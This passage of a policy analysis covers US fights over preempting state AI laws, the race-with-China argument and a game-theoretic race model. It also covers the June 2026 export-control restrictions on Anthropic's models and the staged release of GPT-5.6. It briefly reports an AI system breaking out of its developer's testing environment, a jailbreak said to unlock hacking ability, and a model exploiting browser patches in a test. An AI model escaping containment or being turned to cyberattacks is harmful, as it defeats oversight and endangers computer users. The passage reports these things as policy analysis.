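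Federal pressure may have sped up a change to Colorado's AI Act that Governor Jared Polis already wanted. He had complained about the law since the day he signed it, and had asked for a special session to fix it. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law, and on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

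In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026. He had expressed concern about a "patchwork quilt of regulations" the year before, and CCIA had asked him to veto the law on those grounds.

### From a moratorium to a bargain over catastrophic risk

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework light on protection, while CCIA welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. The proposals had begun to change by then, after the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in return for the state laws it would suspend, had failed. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need support from both parties even with all three branches of government involved.

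Johnson told reporters on June 3 that the coming House framework would not "over-regulate and stifle innovation", according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026). He presented it as a Republican plan, but it also had Democratic sponsors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the legal research group LawAI, and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

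In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Federally licensed organisations would also have assessed whether the developers' precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have run the system, and the sponsors wanted to raise its budget from $15 million to $100 million a year.

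This draft contains the best evidence of diversion in the fight over preemption. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names two California laws that the draft would have overridden, the second only in part. The first requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The second requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video, a duty the draft would have replaced with voluntary federal standards. Both laws deal with present concerns, so the sponsors were offering rules against catastrophe partly in exchange for overriding laws of this kind.

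The draft kept state laws on how people deploy and use AI, along with general laws on civil rights, privacy, labour and copyright. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said it traded away child-safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". That criticism overstates what the preemption clause covered and ignores the new safety duties. Several groups complained, more fairly, that the draft made its rules a ceiling instead of a floor, so states could not add stricter ones.

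AI safety groups opposed the exchange, which suggests that fear of catastrophe had not made them indifferent to present harms. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting the states a "generational mistake", and his group had bought advertisements in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but pointed out that states had already done more on child safety and consumer protection.

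Other opponents had little in common with them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes the conservative Texas congressman Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter", and two union leaders who saw it as a giveaway to billionaires. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the safety half of the bargain because audits might expose trade secrets.

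Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The preemption now applied to frontier safety laws such as SB 53, and the bill no longer displaced rules on present harms in favor of rules on catastrophe.

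The bill that emerged from the effort to preempt state law would impose stricter duties than the state laws do. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 but adds duties as a company's revenue and spending on AI rise. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets nearly the same minimum for casualties and damage as SB 53, and includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control. If a model posed an imminent risk of this kind, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

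Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argued for a federal rule by warning about loss of control, a reason no supporter of the 2025 moratorium had used. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, she said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, apparently a reference to the OpenAI incident. She still wanted America to stay ahead of its adversaries, but she thought this required guardrails as well as innovation.

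Safety groups were more favourable this time. ARI stated its verdict in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). One endorser, in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which is close to Dorsey's condition.

Meanwhile, on July 1, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

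By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had preempted state AI laws. Democrats will control the House from January, and on November 19 Trahan announced that she would rewrite the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause as a floor, so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. As of November 29, she had not released the full text. The change would answer much of the opponents' complaint, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which the industry had wanted Congress to end.

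## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the argument from competition with China

Three weeks after the Senate removed the state-law moratorium from the budget bill, the Trump administration published a national AI policy titled "Winning the Race". The policy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), opens with a statement from Trump that the United States has a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a White House release (2025).

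The plan's main argument, as quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, so American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

In March 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told technology executives at the Hill and Valley Forum that America would win if "government resists the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner (Speaker of the House, 2026). He promised to "regulate only where we must" and warned that America's opportunity to lead would not last indefinitely.

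Some Democrats agree. Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) in response to colleagues who wanted to slow AI down, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a halt to building data centres. Liccardo argued that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century". He wanted Congress to steer the industry, with tax credits for training workers and a single, faster permitting process for data centres that protected local electricity customers.

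### Four premises and three promises

At its strongest, the race argument has four premises:

1. AI will give the leading country decisive economic and military power.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. Regulation slows developers by enough to matter.
4. China will not slow down if the United States does.

The argument needs all four premises. A lead that brings little power is not worth protecting, and a country with a large lead can slow down without losing it. Rules that barely burden developers don't threaten the lead, and if China slowed down too, neither country would fall behind.

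Someone who accepts the premises still has to decide which policies follow from them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that there seemed to be an overwhelming consensus that America must lead. He used that point to attack the administration for allowing exports of some AI chips to China and to promote his own bill restricting them. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the idea of a race to "unlock" policies, including preemption, that Congress should judge on their own merits.

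In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri accepts that national security matters and asks whether deregulation improves it. He calls the belief that governments should give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who hold this belief think each month gained matters more to national security than any risk oversight could reduce, so a country should "win first and tidy up later". Abiri argues that its three promises are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that removing rules makes developers much faster, and that winning the race makes the country safer.

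### How far ahead the United States is

The usual way to measure the lead is to compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are mostly American, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests, finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it, and counts the time between them as the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

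The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. Two other measurements cover only hacking ability. One is from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry. In both, the leading open-weight model came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
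|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score of Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall scores of the leading open-weight models | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Public tests probably make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot, shows a similar discrepancy. The AI newsletter Interconnects reported that it ranked second or third on two overall indexes, and called it a true frontier model built with far fewer resources than its American rivals. In July 2026 the British and American governments published results from their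 own tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

None of these figures directly measures the gap between the two countries. Companies in either country may have stronger unreleased models, and a comparison of open with closed models leaves out any closed Chinese ones.

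Still, the second premise is broadly right about models, but it is much weaker if the Action Plan is right that having the largest ecosystem brings power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. It would take China a long time to close that gap.

Abiri cites the small gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against the race argument. On a popular site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although American companies had attracted almost 12 times as much private investment as Chinese companies in 2024. He explains that training gets cheaper every year, companies publish many of their models, and researchers take what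 they know from one employer to the next. He concludes that moving faster cannot produce a lasting lead.

Later figures complicate this. Of the major open-weight models Raschka discusses, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The frontier had moved by the time these models reached its earlier position. Any particular American advantage lasts only a few months, as Abiri says, but American companies have kept producing new ones and could stay three months ahead for years.

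### What a few months are worth

The value of a three-month lead depends on how AI is supposed to produce power. In the Action Plan's account, AI produces power through markets and standards, as other countries come to depend on American chips and models. A lead of a few months matters little in that competition, because most customers don't need the newest model and care about price and trust. Among open-weight models, which foreign companies can run and adapt for themselves, China is already ahead. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Looser rules for the developers of closed models would do little to change that.

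The other account is that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. The first company to reach this point would then improve its AI faster than its rivals, and its lead would keep growing. Abiri attributes a version of this to Nick Bostrom and calls it the path dependence argument. If it is correct, a difference of three months could determine which company stays ahead.

Abiri answers that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. This is one of his weaker arguments, because none of those technologies could do research on itself. His evidence that a lead doesn't last also comes from a period when people still did most AI research. He cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the 2023 summit, as an example of regulation that brings strategic advantage, but earlier in the article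 he complains that its only binding commitment was to meet again.

The path dependence argument creates a different problem for people who want deregulation, because it assumes that AI will become powerful enough to run its own development. Researchers who fear losing control of AI make much the same assumption. An official who thinks a three-month lead could decide the competition with China for the rest of the century therefore has little reason to dismiss that fear as science fiction.

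### What rules cost developers

Supporters of the race argument have offered few measurements of how much regulation slows frontier developers. Abiri presents much evidence that regulation need not slow them at all, though most of it comes from other industries.

Abiri's best example may be American drug approval. After Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and gave it deadlines, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, even as approvals increased. Britain's financial regulator runs a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out new products under supervision, and one study found that firms in the programme raised 15 percent more funding. Abiri also credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with helping to create Tesla.

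These examples show that a government can run a demanding system efficiently, but not that companies would be slower without one. The drug reviews got faster because Congress improved a process that was already compulsory, and the sandbox helped firms deal with financial rules that already applied to them.

Abiri's evidence on AI itself is thinner. He cites IBM's report that it cleared data for use about 60 percent faster after adopting shared standards for recording where data came from, but these were industry standards, not law. He also cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI, in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the market grow.

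He acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. This supports the complaint that regulation favours large companies, but the complaint applies less to rules such as California's SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from the heavier duties.

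How much a rule would reduce the American lead therefore depends on what it requires. SB 53's disclosure duties seem unlikely to use up a 93-day lead, but a rule that made companies wait for official approval easily could. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed its security. A similar delay for every American model would be about twice as long as the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

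Even then, a company waiting for approval to release a model can keep training its next one and use the finished one internally. The lost revenue may eventually reduce its research spending, but its technical lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Rivals would also have to wait longer to learn from the new model.

Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that companies could carry some burdens and still win the race. In the same speech, he asked them to accept "some minor constraints relative to competitors in foreign countries" and said some friction comes with high standards. The constraints he had in mind were building in America and keeping their technology there, not carrying out safety tests. But if a company can accept those without losing the race, a supporter of safety rules can ask why a reporting duty of similar weight would make it lose.

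### What China requires of its own developers

When the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the world with its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's AI order. In a post that Abiri quotes, Sacks complained that the order had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not."

By 2025, China had already had binding rules on AI for years. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and later that year the government issued rules requiring labels on deepfakes and similar synthetic media. Its Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. They require companies to file details of their algorithms with the government, pass a security assessment and ensure their models' output reflects "core socialist values".

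The Chinese government softened the Interim Measures before they took effect. A draft would have required every provider to get a licence and held companies to a standard of accuracy that no language model could meet. The final version dropped both requirements, which Reuters took as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor cited by Abiri, thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

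Approval also became routine. Within a month of the measures taking effect, 11 companies had been approved. Regulators approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says that regulators approved most leading models within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. ERNIE Bot's long wait therefore seems to have been specific to the system's first months. Abiri uses that wait to show that China is no "wild west", but it is also evidence against his claim that oversight need not slow anyone down.

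These rules refute Sacks' claim that China doesn't regulate AI. They are weaker evidence against the fourth premise, because they apply to products offered to the public and mainly control the content those products can generate. A Chinese company doesn't need approval under the Interim Measures to train a more powerful model if it doesn't offer the model to the public. Abiri cites no Chinese limit on how capable a model may become.

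It is uncertain whether China would accept a limit that both sides could verify if the United States offered one. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and urged them to master advanced chips and software. Abiri says that Beijing endorses responsible development in principle but opposes any international framework that might contain its progress, while Washington has rejected a global pause because authoritarian rivals would ignore it. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other.

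### Whether speed makes a country safer

Third, Abiri disputes the promise that the country that gets there first will be more secure. He tests it over three periods taken from Dario Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony.

- **Within about a year**, the dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. The defences include labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show, and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm. Companies have adopted these only patchily on their own.
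- **Within one to three years**, AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Governments would want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and developers to test their models for dangerous knowledge.
- **After that**, a country might build a system as capable as people and lose control of it. Abiri thinks this mistake could be irreversible, so controls would have to come before deployment.

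Abiri argues that in each period, deregulation removes a defence while the dangerous capability spreads to rivals anyway. A country that gives up oversight for speed is therefore left with a permanent risk after its advantage has gone.

Abiri considers two more objections. Some argue that democracies must build powerful AI first so that it reflects democratic values. He replies that rivals could steal or copy the system and remove its safeguards, as people have done with models that Meta released. Others say that researchers can make frontier systems safe only by experimenting with them, which strict rules might prevent. He answers that researchers already have such systems and still don't understand why they misbehave, and that regulated research can flourish. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, agreed on safety levels at a conference in Asilomar, California,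 and went on to decades of productive work.

The best reply to Abiri uses his own evidence about how fast AI spreads. If American law stopped American companies from releasing a model that is good at hacking, and a Chinese company published an equally capable model six months later, the law would have delayed the danger by six months at most. Regulation by one country may therefore not provide lasting safety, even if deregulation may not provide a lasting lead.

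Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled hacking test by Epoch AI which shows that the danger is real. When a browser's developers fix a flaw, an attacker can study the fix and work out how to exploit computers that haven't received it yet. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An American law would not have kept that ability from anyone who could download the model.

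A lead of a few months is still useful here, because defenders could use the stronger American models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open-weight model. Abiri underrates this point in favor of the race argument. But the benefit depends on using the time well, for example by giving defenders early access and delaying wider release, and a policy of only pushing developers to go faster would do neither.

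Some rules would also protect the US lead. Abiri notes that hackers stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023. Requiring developers to guard their models against theft, as the EU AI Act does, slows them a little but could stop a rival from gaining months of progress at once.

### A model of a race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of competition to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

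A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The other team therefore does better by cutting safety to win whenever *s* is greater than *d* / *e*. The leader can foresee this, so it chooses *d* / *e*, or 1 if *d* / *e* is more than 1.

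If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If it chose 0.6 instead, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The rival would prefer that, because its payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. Raising enmity to 1 halves the leader's safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster becomes 80 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4, with enmity back at 0.5, raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

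The race argument has some support, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But hostility makes the race more dangerous, so politicians who describe a rival's success as a catastrophe may be increasing the risk.

The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. In the table, the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, and an added rule requires a safety level of at least 0.5.

| Who must obey the rule | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
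|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader only | Rival | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| Both teams | Leader | Just under 0.7 | About 30% |

A rule that applies only to the leader makes things worse, because the rival overtakes the leader and takes more risk than the leader would have taken, which is what people who make the race argument fear. Applying the same rule to both makes things much better. The rival can't go below 0.5, so the leader can safely go up to almost 0.7 and still win.

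A very strict rule on the leader alone would make it lose the race, but the world would still be safer than with no rule, because the rival would no longer have to hurry so much. If the leader had to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the rival could win with almost 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 40 percent.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds that adding teams can increase the danger. Surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase it too. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, so publishing the exact gap between American and Chinese models might do some harm.

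The model leaves out several things that matter for policy. The winner takes everything in the model, whereas rivals have matched each recent AI model within months. Safety work always slows a team down in the model, although in practice a more reliable product may also sell better. Capabilities are fixed, so a team can't extend its lead by investing more or by keeping chips from its rival. The model also covers only one race, so the teams can't learn from an accident or build trust by inspecting each other.

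Applying the model to two countries also leaves out the competition within each of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's best model was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. The leading American companies were therefore one another's nearest rivals. In the model, teams with equal capabilities and any enmity choose no safety at all. American law can bind all three companies, though not Chinese ones, so a federal rule could reduce the pressure that American developers put on each other even if China refused to join.

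### Did the extinction warnings feed the race?

American politicians were talking about an AI race with China long before 2023. Roll Call reports that in the autumn of 2016 Ted Cruz, who later promoted the state-law moratorium, opened a Senate hearing by warning that ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia could have "grave implications for national security". In 2017 China announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in AI.

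By 2021 the AI race with China was a mainstream concern in Washington. That March, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The commission wanted the government to spend far more on AI and to organise itself for competition. Its report came out 20 months before ChatGPT and two years before the pause letter.

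The 2023 warnings therefore didn't create the race argument, but they could have strengthened it, and the two sometimes appear together. Two months after signing the extinction statement, Amodei told the Senate that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. He also said that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries who did not share the country's values. Abiri thinks that presenting the danger this way encourages acceleration. However, Amodei was warning about threats to the nation, and he was rejecting a pause rather than regulation in general. His later support for SB 53 also suggests that he didn't think competition with China ruled out regulation.

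Beall's testimony in 2025 combined the two more directly, but he wanted America to win only the commercial race. *Racing to the Precipice* connects them differently. Bostrom was among the earliest writers on existential risk, and the paper assumes that the first powerful AI will transform the world. People who feared extinction therefore helped develop the idea behind the first premise, that whoever builds such a machine gains enormous power. They meant it as a warning against racing, but a reader can accept the claim about power and ignore the warning.

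The industry's submissions to the government in March 2025, as it prepared the Action Plan, show how far the argument had moved from extinction. Abiri quotes OpenAI as warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and arguing that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and it argued against the earlier alarm, complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted officials to be able to test powerful systems. The companies had obvious commercial reasons to want fewer state rules, whatever their leaders believed about extinction.

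The politicians' reasons are similar to those from before 2023. The Action Plan discusses standards, economic benefits and military strength. Johnson's speech in March 2026 doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, and compares AI to the moon landing and the Panama Canal. Liccardo talks about jobs and electricity bills. Their language is more urgent than Cruz's was in 2016, but ChatGPT and China's own progress are enough to explain that. When Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order, he pointed to the release of DeepSeek's R1.

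## US control of model releases in June 2026

Less than a year after publishing its plan to win the AI race, the Trump administration began deciding who could use the newest American models. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a few customers at first. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking.

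### The executive order

By May the White House had drafted an order under which the government would examine powerful models before release. It invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned to object, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. Opponents' most prominent objection was that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Trump said he had postponed the order because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to CBS News.

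Twelve days later, on June 2, he signed a version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
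2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than that. The same section of the order rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House denied that it was overseeing models and, in a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, called such oversight "government overreach".

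Trump's stated aims were to protect computer networks, stop adversaries from stealing American technology and keep the country dominant in AI. The order does not mention extinction or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. It also notes that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

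The disclaimer limits what officials can do under one section of the order, but it does not cover the separate powers over exports that the Commerce Department already had.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Jassy worried that people could "jailbreak" Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or get around their built-in safeguards.

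Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which it had launched that week. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted an Anthropic source who said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

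Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. It had never used one this broadly.

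Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule for cases where a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to restrict people from every foreign country.

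Lutnick's letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Between 2009 and 2014, the department had said in three opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

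### The reasons officials gave

The letter's stated concern was foreign access. Reuters journalists Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. When officials argued with Anthropic, they focused on cyberattacks, and Fortune reported that they believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The two concerns are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service would have an obvious use for a model that can break into computers. None of these officials cited extinction or the danger of a model escaping human control.

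Some told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order, and one said, "They screwed us." But the order was voluntary, and the framework it called for did not exist yet, because agencies had until August 1 to write it. Anthropic had also spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak mattered. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that recalling models for flaws this small would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest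 in playing down the problem, and it conceded that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. The government published no evidence that would let anyone else settle the dispute.

Another possible motive is a grudge. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of the company's models. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and suspected them of continuing the feud. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks denied any connection to the dispute and blamed Anthropic for not fixing the jailbreak.

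### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, but only for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had requested this. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, so the request makes it less likely that a grudge explains the whole policy. OpenAI did have a strong reason to agree, because the government had just forced a competitor's models offline.

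Both of Anthropic's models were available again on July 1, and on July 8 the administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch. Lutnick was central to the talks with Anthropic, but the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the NSA also joined the technical discussions (Axios, *How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

| | Under the June 2 order | In June and July 2026 |
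|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Anthropic faced penalties; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| When does the government step in? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | After release for Fable 5; before launch for GPT-5.6 |
| Who decides? | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models; the White House asked OpenAI to delay |
| By what test? | A classified measure of hacking ability | A reported jailbreak for Anthropic; no public test for OpenAI |
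| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and government choose together | Organisations on Lutnick's list for Mythos 5; partners disclosed to the government for GPT-5.6 |

### Sacks's objection and the cost to the race

Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but he objected once the government also restricted OpenAI. He wrote that Trump was right when he said a year earlier that America would win the AI race by being "pro-innovation", and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* explains the fear that Washington would slow American companies down while their Chinese rivals faced no such restriction.

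The delays were short. Anthropic's models were off the general market for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 12 days after its limited launch. Axios reported that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity, which would make even a brief restriction pointless. But Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that China's leading open-weight model was still months behind in hacking. If that is right, the delays used up little of the American lead and might have given defenders some time.

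Uncertainty probably cost the industry more. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off in an afternoon. By August the British government was studying what losing access to American models would do to its economy, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

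### A licensing system in practice

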